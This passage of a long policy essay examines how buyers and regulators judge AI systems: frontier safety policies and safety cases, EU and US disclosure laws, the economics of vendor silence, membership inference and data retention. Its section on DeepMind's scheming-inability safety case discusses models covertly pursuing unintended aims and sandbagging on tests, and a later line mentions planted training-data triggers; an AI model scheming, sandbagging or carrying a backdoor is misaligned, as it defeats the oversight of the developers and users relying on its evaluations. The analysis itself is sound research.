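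The policy Anthropic applied in 2025 required it to show that a model was well below a threshold. Under the current policy, a model meets the threshold for automated research only if Anthropic determines that it does, so an uncertain case now counts as below the threshold. That determination also affects outside scrutiny, because unless the trust requests an external review, one is compulsory only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold.

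Anthropic has partly made up for this. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the equivalent threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It concluded that the model had not reached it, but published a sabotage risk report anyway.

### Safety cases and their reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. A developer that writes one accepts the burden of proof, because it has to show that the system is safe enough instead of waiting for critics to find a fault. Normally an independent judge decides whether a burden of proof has been met, but AI developers usually judge their own safety cases.

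Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, checked DeepMind's safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little help from the company. They praised its unusually clear structure, but found that it did not define "severe harm" or explain how widely Google would use the model internally. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the case when it released Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

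They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it. CrowdStrike is the better example, because the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion in losses, which Knight Capital did not reach.

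The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails Google DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the tested abilities in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The case will also become outdated quickly, since it depends on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful.

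Anthropic's August report has a similar structure, with numbered claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The research group METR has reviewed some of the company's earlier risk reports. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hard to count as independent when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation, a safety case begins during design and continues until the aircraft is retired. Engineers consider an engine safe because of the choices they made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the argument. AI developers mostly start a safety case once the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because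 testers did not find it doing anything dangerous. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly conclude that frontier developers' wider safety practices often diverge from established risk management, or may even undermine it.

This criticism seems right about timing. If a developer chooses a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, testing the finished model may not recover the lost information. But engineers in older industries can also trace how a part fails, while AI developers often cannot trace why a model did something. More careful design would therefore help, but it would not give AI developers the kind of evidence an engine maker has.

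The person deciding on a release can also fail to understand a good safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and others warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent case that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it.

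They add that developers do not give customers safety cases for the models inside their products. Even a safety case that covered only a few faults would help the benefits office, because the vendor could build on it and the office could see which uses the developer had never considered.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can ask them to restrict or withdraw one, and can fine them if they refuse. The Act is partly a system of conditions because developers bear a burden of proof that continues after release.

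The conditions depend on what developers report. Article 55 requires them to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. If a regulator learns about incidents only when a developer decides they qualify, it has the same weakness as a county that relies on its vendor to report harmful updates.

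California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's similar law allows 72 hours, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both laws already require developers to publish test summaries, frameworks and system cards.

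Both laws impose a burden of production. The developer has to put evidence forward, but no official has to find it convincing before the release. California can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable but also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less. (Anthropic deals with the law's requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy.)

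Federal practice is closer to precaution, but it lacks the constraints that the European Commission places on precaution. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says the Trump administration is regularly blocking frontier model releases using criteria it has not specified. Without knowing the criteria, developers can't tell what standard they have to meet, and the public can't judge whether a refusal was proportionate.

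One proposed federal framework would require a government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could not block a model, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Between 1938 and 1962, American drug law also let companies proceed if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA could object before then. If the evaluator were understaffed, it could miss its deadlines, and the requirement would have almost no effect.

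### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a stronger law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control over the pace of development.

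*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises the proposed limits. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, as a precaution that would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong. Assessments and audits would put a burden of proof on developers, and evaluators would keep checking, as conditional approval requires. The government could block training or releases, so the developer would not have the final decision.

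Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work can keep up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it, which is why Amodei wants legislation that binds everyone.

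David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable because large developers already run many of these tests and can afford auditors, while a new company would have to pay for both before it had much revenue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

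But two parts of the proposal are hard to explain as capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted favorable rules would more likely ask Congress to override the states and limit its liability. The waiting period would also be hardest on whichever developer had the strongest model.

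Sacks's alternative would leave the industry with more control. He said in September that safety was the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI was becoming a panic, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Under that approach, a developer would set the safety standard, judge its own evidence and decide whether to release the model.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The leaders of other large developers were more favorable to regulation in general. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI's leaders also want companies to prove that their safety measures work before they build more capable systems. Neither company's position specifies how strong the proof would have to be. Unless Congress sets that standard in law, a government with the power to block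 releases could keep using criteria that nobody outside it has seen.

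## What a vendor's silence shows

A law can force a vendor or developer to answer questions, but most buyers have no such law to rely on. If the vendor ignores the benefits office's question about retention, the office has to decide what to infer. Before asking, the office put the chance that the vendor keeps and reuses the files at 0.15. A well-known argument in economics implies that, after getting no answer, the office should be almost certain that the vendor does.

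### The unravelling argument

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both set out the argument. Suppose five vendors keep customers' files for one, two, three, four and five years, and the office wants the shortest time. If they all stay silent, the office can't tell them apart and assumes each keeps files for the average time, three years. The one-year vendor loses business this way, so it publishes its policy. The average among the silent vendors rises to three and a half years, so the two-year vendor publishes too. The three-year and four-year vendors then publish for the same reason. Only the five-year vendor gains nothing by publishing, so the office can conclude that a silent vendor keeps files for five years.

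Grossman showed that even a seller with no rivals and no repeat customers can't hide poor quality from buyers who reason correctly. In his example, a box could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Likewise, if a vendor promises to delete files "within 90 days", the office should assume the vendor keeps them for all 90.

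Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that a seller withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything. If vendors and buyers behaved like this, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

The argument works only if disclosure is free, the vendor knows the answer, the buyer can check it, and the buyer draws the right conclusion when the vendor gives no answer. With AI systems, all four conditions often fail.

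### Why good vendors also stay silent

A developer can lose its advantage over competitors through disclosure. When xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block a California disclosure law, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer with excellent data has at least as much reason to make this argument as one with poor data.

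Even a modest publishing cost can stop the unravelling partway. Suppose a vendor loses $10,000 in business for each year by which the office overestimates its retention, and publishing its policy costs $12,000. The one-year vendor still publishes, because being taken for a three-year vendor would cost it $20,000. The two-year vendor publishes to avoid losing $15,000. But the three-year vendor would gain only $10,000 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the office can infer only that a silent vendor's retention is three, four or five years.

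A vendor may also be silent because it doesn't know what the developer's servers keep, and a vendor that does know can pretend not to. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can detect withholding, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know", but the office has no way to verify that.

Claims about retention are also hard to check. If a vendor can lie safely, it can keep the files and say that it deletes them, so a buyer learns no more from its answer than from silence. For facts that are too costly to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty on something the buyer can observe. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car was built but will notice if it breaks down, and a seller who knows the car is good can afford to promise full compensation. In his model, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of low quality.

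The office could ask for a warranty under which the vendor pays whenever a claimant loses money because a summary left out something in the file, since an appeal can reveal such errors. But Grossman's basic result assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure. Caseworkers can affect it by not opening the files, so even a vendor with a good product might refuse to cover every loss. A vendor that doesn't know how often the developer's model fails might refuse too. A refusal is therefore some evidence against the assistant, but much weaker than it would be in Grossman's model.

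Buyers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the facts that the seller has, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. A vendor that fills ten pages with time savings and customer testimonials may be doing this. The office can partly prevent it by asking a few specific questions of its own.

### Whether buyers are suspicious enough

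*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the remaining condition in a laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If the unravelling argument were right, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when shown nothing.

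Senders revealed high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld. For instance, if senders hid only the 1s and 2s, and hid them equally often, the hidden numbers would average 1.5, so a guess of 2.5 would be one point too high. Senders hid low numbers because they expected receivers to guess too high. Their beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

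Receivers in the game trusted silent senders too much when they didn't get repeated feedback. Public buyers usually don't get it either, since a county may buy a tool like this once in several years and seldom finds out what a silent vendor was hiding. The game was also easier than a real purchase, because every receiver knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to show it. The office doesn't know whether its vendor has the missing information, so it is more excusable for the office to trust a silent vendor.

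### How far silence should move the estimate

How much the office learns from silence depends on how much more common it is among vendors that keep files than among those that delete them. By Bayes' rule,

P(keeps | silent) = P(keeps) · P(silent | keeps) / [P(keeps) · P(silent | keeps) + P(deletes) · P(silent | deletes)]

Suppose that vendors that keep files stay silent 95% of the time and vendors that delete them stay silent 60% of the time. Starting from 0.15, the chance that a silent vendor keeps the files is

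0.15 × 0.95 / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.1425 / 0.6525 ≈ 0.22

With the payoffs used earlier, full use is the best choice only when the estimate is below 0.1875. The vendor's silence raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.22, which changes the office's decision because the pilot is then worth about $22,500 and full use about $12,600. If both kinds of vendor were equally likely to stay silent, the estimate would remain at 0.15 and the office should adopt the assistant fully.

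The next table varies how often vendors that delete files stay silent and holds the rate for other vendors at 95%. It also shows the results for an office that follows maxmin expected utility. Such an office acts on the top of its range, which is 0.40 before it asks.

| Silence among vendors that delete files | Best guess after silence | Choice by expected utility | Top of range after silence | Choice by maxmin expected utility |
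|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15 | Full use | 0.40 | Pilot |
| 60% | 0.22 | Pilot | 0.51 | Decline |
| 20% | 0.46 | Pilot | 0.76 | Decline |
| 0% | 1.00 | Decline | 1.00 | Decline |

The bottom row represents the unravelling argument, in which every vendor with good news announces it. Most real cases probably fall well above that row. An office that acts on its best guess doesn't need to know the silence rates exactly, because the pilot beats full use whenever vendors that keep files are more than about 1.3 times as likely to stay silent as vendors that delete them. Silence alone would justify declining only if vendors that keep files were nearly six times as likely to stay silent.

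The calculation assumes that vendors who answer tell the truth. That assumption is more plausible if the contract includes the answer as a term, with damages for breaking it.

### What vendors wrote on 39 fact sheets

The silence rates in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The closest evidence comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments unrelated to the research group GovAI. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a product's purpose and how they built and tested it. More than 300 public bodies use the form, so it is roughly what a real benefits office would send.

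*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined the 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each sheet as 1 (minimal disclosure), 2 (partial) or 3 (substantive), using a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

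Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten got the middle score, and seven had a substantive answer. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even the answers with the middle score usually left out whose records the data contained. For example, the vendor of a permit-review tool said it had trained on past projects from municipal permitting departments but didn't name the municipalities.

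Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned some way of measuring performance. Other vendors reported a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test, and none had used a publicly available dataset. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits. One claimed that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%, which doesn't show whether the reports were right. This behaviour looks a lot like that of the seller in Milgrom's model who reports the most favourable facts, though Kuehnert and colleagues are careful not to infer bad faith from the text.

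In the interviews, vendors' reasons for withholding information would apply to good and bad products alike. They worried that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything a vendor told a government. One said that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and another described its methods as "our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and couldn't see its training data. Vendors also used the sheets to advertise, since the coalition publishes them in a searchable registry. The coalition mostly checked sheets for completeness rather than accuracy, so vendors lost little by being vague.

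These reasons raise the silence rate among vendors with nothing to hide, which moves the office towards the top of the table. The overall rates of silence and file-keeping also limit what silence can show. Suppose vendors disclose as little about retention as they did about training data, where 22 of 39 (56%) disclosed next to nothing. If 15 vendors in 100 keep files and 56 in 100 are silent, at most 15 of the 56 silent vendors, or 27%, can be keeping files. That could be enough to make the office choose a pilot over full use, but it is below the 50% at which declining becomes the better choice.

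Vendors probably have less excuse for silence about retention, though. A competitor learns almost nothing useful from "we delete each file within a day", whereas a list of data sources might help it build a better product. The office should therefore give more weight to an unanswered question about retention than to one about training data. The sample also consists of vendors that chose to join a transparency scheme. Vendors outside it may well disclose less, and if both good and bad ones disclose less, their silence is even less informative.

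The office can make silence more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. It could take answers in confidence, as far as its state's public-records law allows, and accept "we don't know, but this company does" as an answer. Suppose this reduced silence from 60% to 20% among vendors that delete files and left it at 95% among vendors that don't. The office's estimate of the probability that a still-silent vendor doesn't delete files would then rise to 46%. At that level, full use would clearly be wrong, and the pilot would be barely worth running.

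Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the fact sheet to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or tests for the evaluation. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but useful answer because it trusted that the question wasn't a trap. The recommendation is sensible for an office with time to ask follow-up questions. But a vendor has little reason to improve a vague answer unless the office might otherwise buy less from it, so the office should also discuss what happens if a better answer never comes.

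### Laws that require an answer

When voluntary disclosure fails, a legislature can require disclosure. This reduces the competitive disadvantage of disclosing, because rivals have to disclose too. The law can also put the duty on the developer, who has the facts, instead of the vendor, who may not. A developer that leaves a required answer blank then breaks the law, whatever its reason.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template that sets the minimum detail. A developer must give the approximate size of its data, list the main public datasets and describe any data it took from users. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from, ranked by amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. It doesn't have to name the companies that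 licensed data to it. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, and they will have retired many of those models by then.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

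A high-level summary could be almost as uninformative as the worst fact sheets. One vendor told the GovAI Coalition that its models were trained on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which describes nearly every language model. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that policies that rely on voluntary or mandatory self-disclosure may run into the same problems. The European template seems better designed in this respect, because a missing list of domains is easier to spot and harder to dispute than a paragraph with too little detail.

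CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the Californian law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were among several companies working to comply with it. xAI, which tied for the lowest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, challenged the law in court three days before it took effect. It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI asked for an injunction in January, arguing that the law was too vague and took its valuable data without compensation.

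Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, so the law stayed in force. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, notes that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that in May xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom". Outside groups filed briefs in July, and CAIDP expected an opinion later in the year. One brief in favour of transparency came from the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which specialises in the First Amendment. The institute's summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), says the public needs to know more about these systems to make informed decisions about using them.

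xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger against a law that demanded the datasets themselves. A summary of where the data came from and when tells a competitor something, but much less than the data would. The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, and California could meet it by adopting something like the European template.

Even if the law survives, the office won't get answers to most of its questions. An assistant sold only to government offices may not count as publicly available. The developer's summary for the underlying model would still help, but only if the vendor says which model it uses. Neither the Californian nor the European summary covers how long a vendor keeps a customer's files, though either could show that a developer trains on personal data or on what users type.

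Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a more selective duty to disclose. They argue that companies and agencies can use trade secrecy claims to hide bias or careless design, so regulators shouldn't accept those claims at face value. Under their proposal, a decision-maker would be presumed to owe further disclosure if its system's error rates differed strongly between social groups, or if the errors fell mostly in one direction. The decision-maker could try to rebut that presumption. Error rates are a convenient trigger because a company can publish them without revealing how its system works.

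Under this rule, the benefits office's vendor could keep its training data private until tests showed, for example, that its system's summaries played down women's needs. The vendor would then have to explain the pattern or disclose more. This would put pressure on the vendors most likely to be hiding something. But somebody has to measure the errors first, and more than half of the vendors in the fact sheet study reported no results.

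### When opacity hurts the party that controls it

These remedies assume that a company benefits from keeping its secrets. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a model in which complete secrecy isn't always the best policy, even for the party that controls the information. A system accepts or rejects people, as a lender or an employer might, and people can change their applications with some effort. The system can publish its exact rule, publish nothing, or publish a set of possible rules that includes the true one. People who face a set of rules prepare for the worst case, as in maxmin expected utility, so they change their applications only if the new version will satisfy every rule in the set.

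If people know nothing about the system's rule, nobody can prepare, including qualified people who would have been accepted if they had known what to show. If people know the whole rule, some unqualified people change just enough to pass. In theory, the system's maximum accuracy is the same in both cases, but partial disclosure can raise it. In one simulation, the system classified 88.4% of people correctly when they were shown its exact rule, 94.5% when they were shown two possible rules, and 99.2% when they were shown three. In another, some ambiguity also reduced the effort that qualified people needed to be accepted, but more ambiguity increased it again.

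These simulations used artificial data, and the model describes applicants facing a decision rule, so it applies more directly to a county deciding what to tell claimants than to a vendor deciding what to tell a county. A vendor wants to win the sale, and whether secrecy helps depends on how the buyer responds. If the office announces that it will offer only a pilot to vendors that don't answer the retention question, a vendor that deletes its files gives up a full contract by staying silent. If the office ignores unanswered questions, that vendor loses nothing by staying silent.

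## How far outside testing can replace disclosure

A buyer whose questions go unanswered can still test the system. Some people think testing is enough, because a buyer can observe how the system behaves, and its behavior is what matters. If the assistant's summaries keep every appeal deadline and describe women and men in the same terms, the benefits office has little reason to care which web pages the developer trained it on. The FDA uses similar reasoning when it approves a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. Others object that some facts can't be detected from a system's output. A summary looks the same whether the vendor deletes the claimant's file a second later or keeps it for ten years.

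Testing is a fairly good substitute for a list of training data, at least for an office that only wants accurate summaries, but it reveals almost nothing about data retention.

### Guessing what a model was trained on

Membership inference means using a model's responses to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than new text. In the simplest version, a tester gives the model a text, measures the probability it assigned to each word given the words before it, and guesses that the text was in the training data if those probabilities are high.

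Researchers usually score methods for detecting training data by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Some early results looked good because the tests were flawed. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a popular test that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as texts the model had not been trained on. Writing changes over six years, so a program that only counted words, without access to the model, identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The program did much better than the best published method.

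Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the training data and copies of the model saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts a model processed just before a save were of the same kind as those it processed just after. Word-counting programs could no longer tell the two groups apart. Six of the real methods, tried on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), also failed. Their AUCs were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

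The best of these 30 results came from the smallest model, where one method caught 2.5% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Even if that wasn't luck, it would be little use to a buyer. A buyer who thought there was a 15% chance that a text was in the training data would raise the estimate to 31% if the method flagged it, but lower it only to 14.8% if it didn't.

One reason for the failure is that each text leaves a weaker signal when developers train a large model on huge amounts of text and use most of it only once or a few times, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Another is that it can be unclear what counts as "in the training data." *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text the developer never used may overlap heavily with one it did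 use, and that a reworded copy can preserve sensitive details without matching the original. However, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods did considerably better on code from GitHub.

Stronger methods exist, but they need information that a buyer doesn't have. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models. To test whether a text was in one model's training data, they compared that model with 128 others of the same design, each trained on a different random half of the same pool of text. This beat guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, but under realistic training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. An office that doesn't know what the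 developer trained on can't build the comparison models, and couldn't afford to even if it knew.

These experiments used models far smaller than today's commercial ones, so they don't rule out better results on a large model, but a county shouldn't count on them.

The office has one advantage over other testers if it wants to know whether somebody has trained a later model on its files. It decides which files to send, so it can hold back a random half as a clean comparison group. It also doesn't need to be right about any single file. If a method had a true AUC of 0.55, 1,000 files sent and 1,000 held back would be enough to show that somebody had used the batch, because chance alone would rarely move the score by more than about 0.025. The office would still need a method that works without comparison models, and access to the model's word probabilities, which a finished product may not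 provide. The test would probably work best on a small model that a vendor had trained on the county's files several times over. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

### Testing on the office's own files

The office can learn most of what it wants to know by testing for faults directly, without seeing the training data. It could repeat Rickman's gender-swap experiment on 300 of its own closed cases. If the assistant plays down women's needs, the office will see it, whether the cause is the training data, the vendor's instructions or something nobody has thought of.

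Nobody could have predicted from a list of training sources that Google's Gemma would show the bias and Meta's Llama 3 would not. The descriptions that developers actually publish are even less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the training data for both as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The office can learn almost nothing from that description about which faults to look for.

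Tests on the office's files can't show whether the developer had the right to use its training data, which matters if a court might later force it to withdraw the model. They also can't rule out that somebody planted material in that data to make the model misbehave in response to a particular phrase, unless the phrase happens to appear in the test files.

### Retention leaves no trace

The office might invent a claimant with an unusual name, send in her file, and ask the developer's newest model about her a year later. If the model produced her invented address, somebody must have trained on the file. If it didn't, the office would have learned very little. The vendor could have kept the file without training on it, and a model that never repeats a text may still have learned from it. (Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text from a model and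 how well their method identified it as training data.)

So the office needs some other kind of evidence. The usual candidates each leave something unverified.

| Substitute | What it gives the office | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | An outsider's check of the company's controls over a stated period | Systems the auditor didn't examine, and anything that changes afterwards |
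| Contractual warranty | Compensation if the vendor keeps files and the office finds out | Whether the vendor keeps them |
| Zero-retention service | A promise not to store prompts or answers at all | What the promise covers, and whether other companies in the chain store anything |
| Open-weight model on the office's own machines | Files that never leave the building | The training data, and the office's own security |

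Audits and warranties share a weakness because both usually concern what a company intends to do with data it holds, and someone else can change those plans.

### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. By 2025 the newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted to know whether conversations users had deleted contained an unusual amount of evidence of copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, Wang, 2025).

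Until then, OpenAI had generally removed deleted chats within 30 days, as well as data that businesses sent through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order ended that protection for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or the separate version for schools and universities. It also did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI had never stored.

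OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, and the judge signed a new order on 9 October, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports. OpenAI could resume deleting conversations from 26 September onwards. But it had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it had to continue preserving the output of certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In late October, OpenAI wrote that it was still securely storing some user data from April to September, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

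Suppose the benefits office's vendor had built its assistant on OpenAI's ordinary API that spring. The outputs in question would have been the summaries, with their diagnoses and addresses. An auditor who visited in April could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI deleted everything within 30 days, but the report would have been out of date by mid-May. A warranty would not have helped much either, because such promises normally make an exception for legal duties, as OpenAI's did. The data stayed well guarded, and there is no sign that any leaked. Still, ChatGPT Enterprise customers were safe because the court excluded them, a decision that zero-retention customers did not depend on.

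### What zero retention covers

This seems to make a zero-retention service the best choice for an office that can't run a model itself. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also applies to logs, metadata and safety signals, whether any employee can read customers' content, and who holds the encryption keys. The office should also ask whether the vendor keeps copies on its own servers, because a zero-retention agreement between the vendor and the developer doesn't cover them.

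The terms can also change with a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic, including traffic sent through other companies' cloud services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Customers could keep their old terms by staying on older models, but that option gets worse as those models age.

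After businesses objected, Anthropic softened the rule. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of the models under these terms, the default minimum for Fable models is still 30 days, but eligible customers can temporarily use them with zero retention, an option Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. For a public body, that seems better than another promise, because the office could check what was stored there and who had access, although it would still have to trust that no second copy existed.

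Running an open-weight model on its own machines is the only way the office can completely stop depending on the vendor for an answer. The office can block the machines from contacting the internet and confirm that the block works. It would have to pay for hardware and staff to maintain it, and might have to accept worse summaries. On the invented payoffs used earlier, full use without the bad case is worth $100,000 a year, and the best hosted option is worth $40,000 at the office's original guess of 0.15 for the probability of the bad case. Running the model locally is therefore better if it costs less than $60,000 a year, including any loss of quality. If the vendor's silence has raised the guess to 0.22, that limit rises to about $77,000.

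### What a clean test shows about rare faults

Testing works well for common faults and badly for rare ones, and a short calculation shows how badly. Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of files. The chance that n files, chosen at random, all come out right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

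When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That means if the rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

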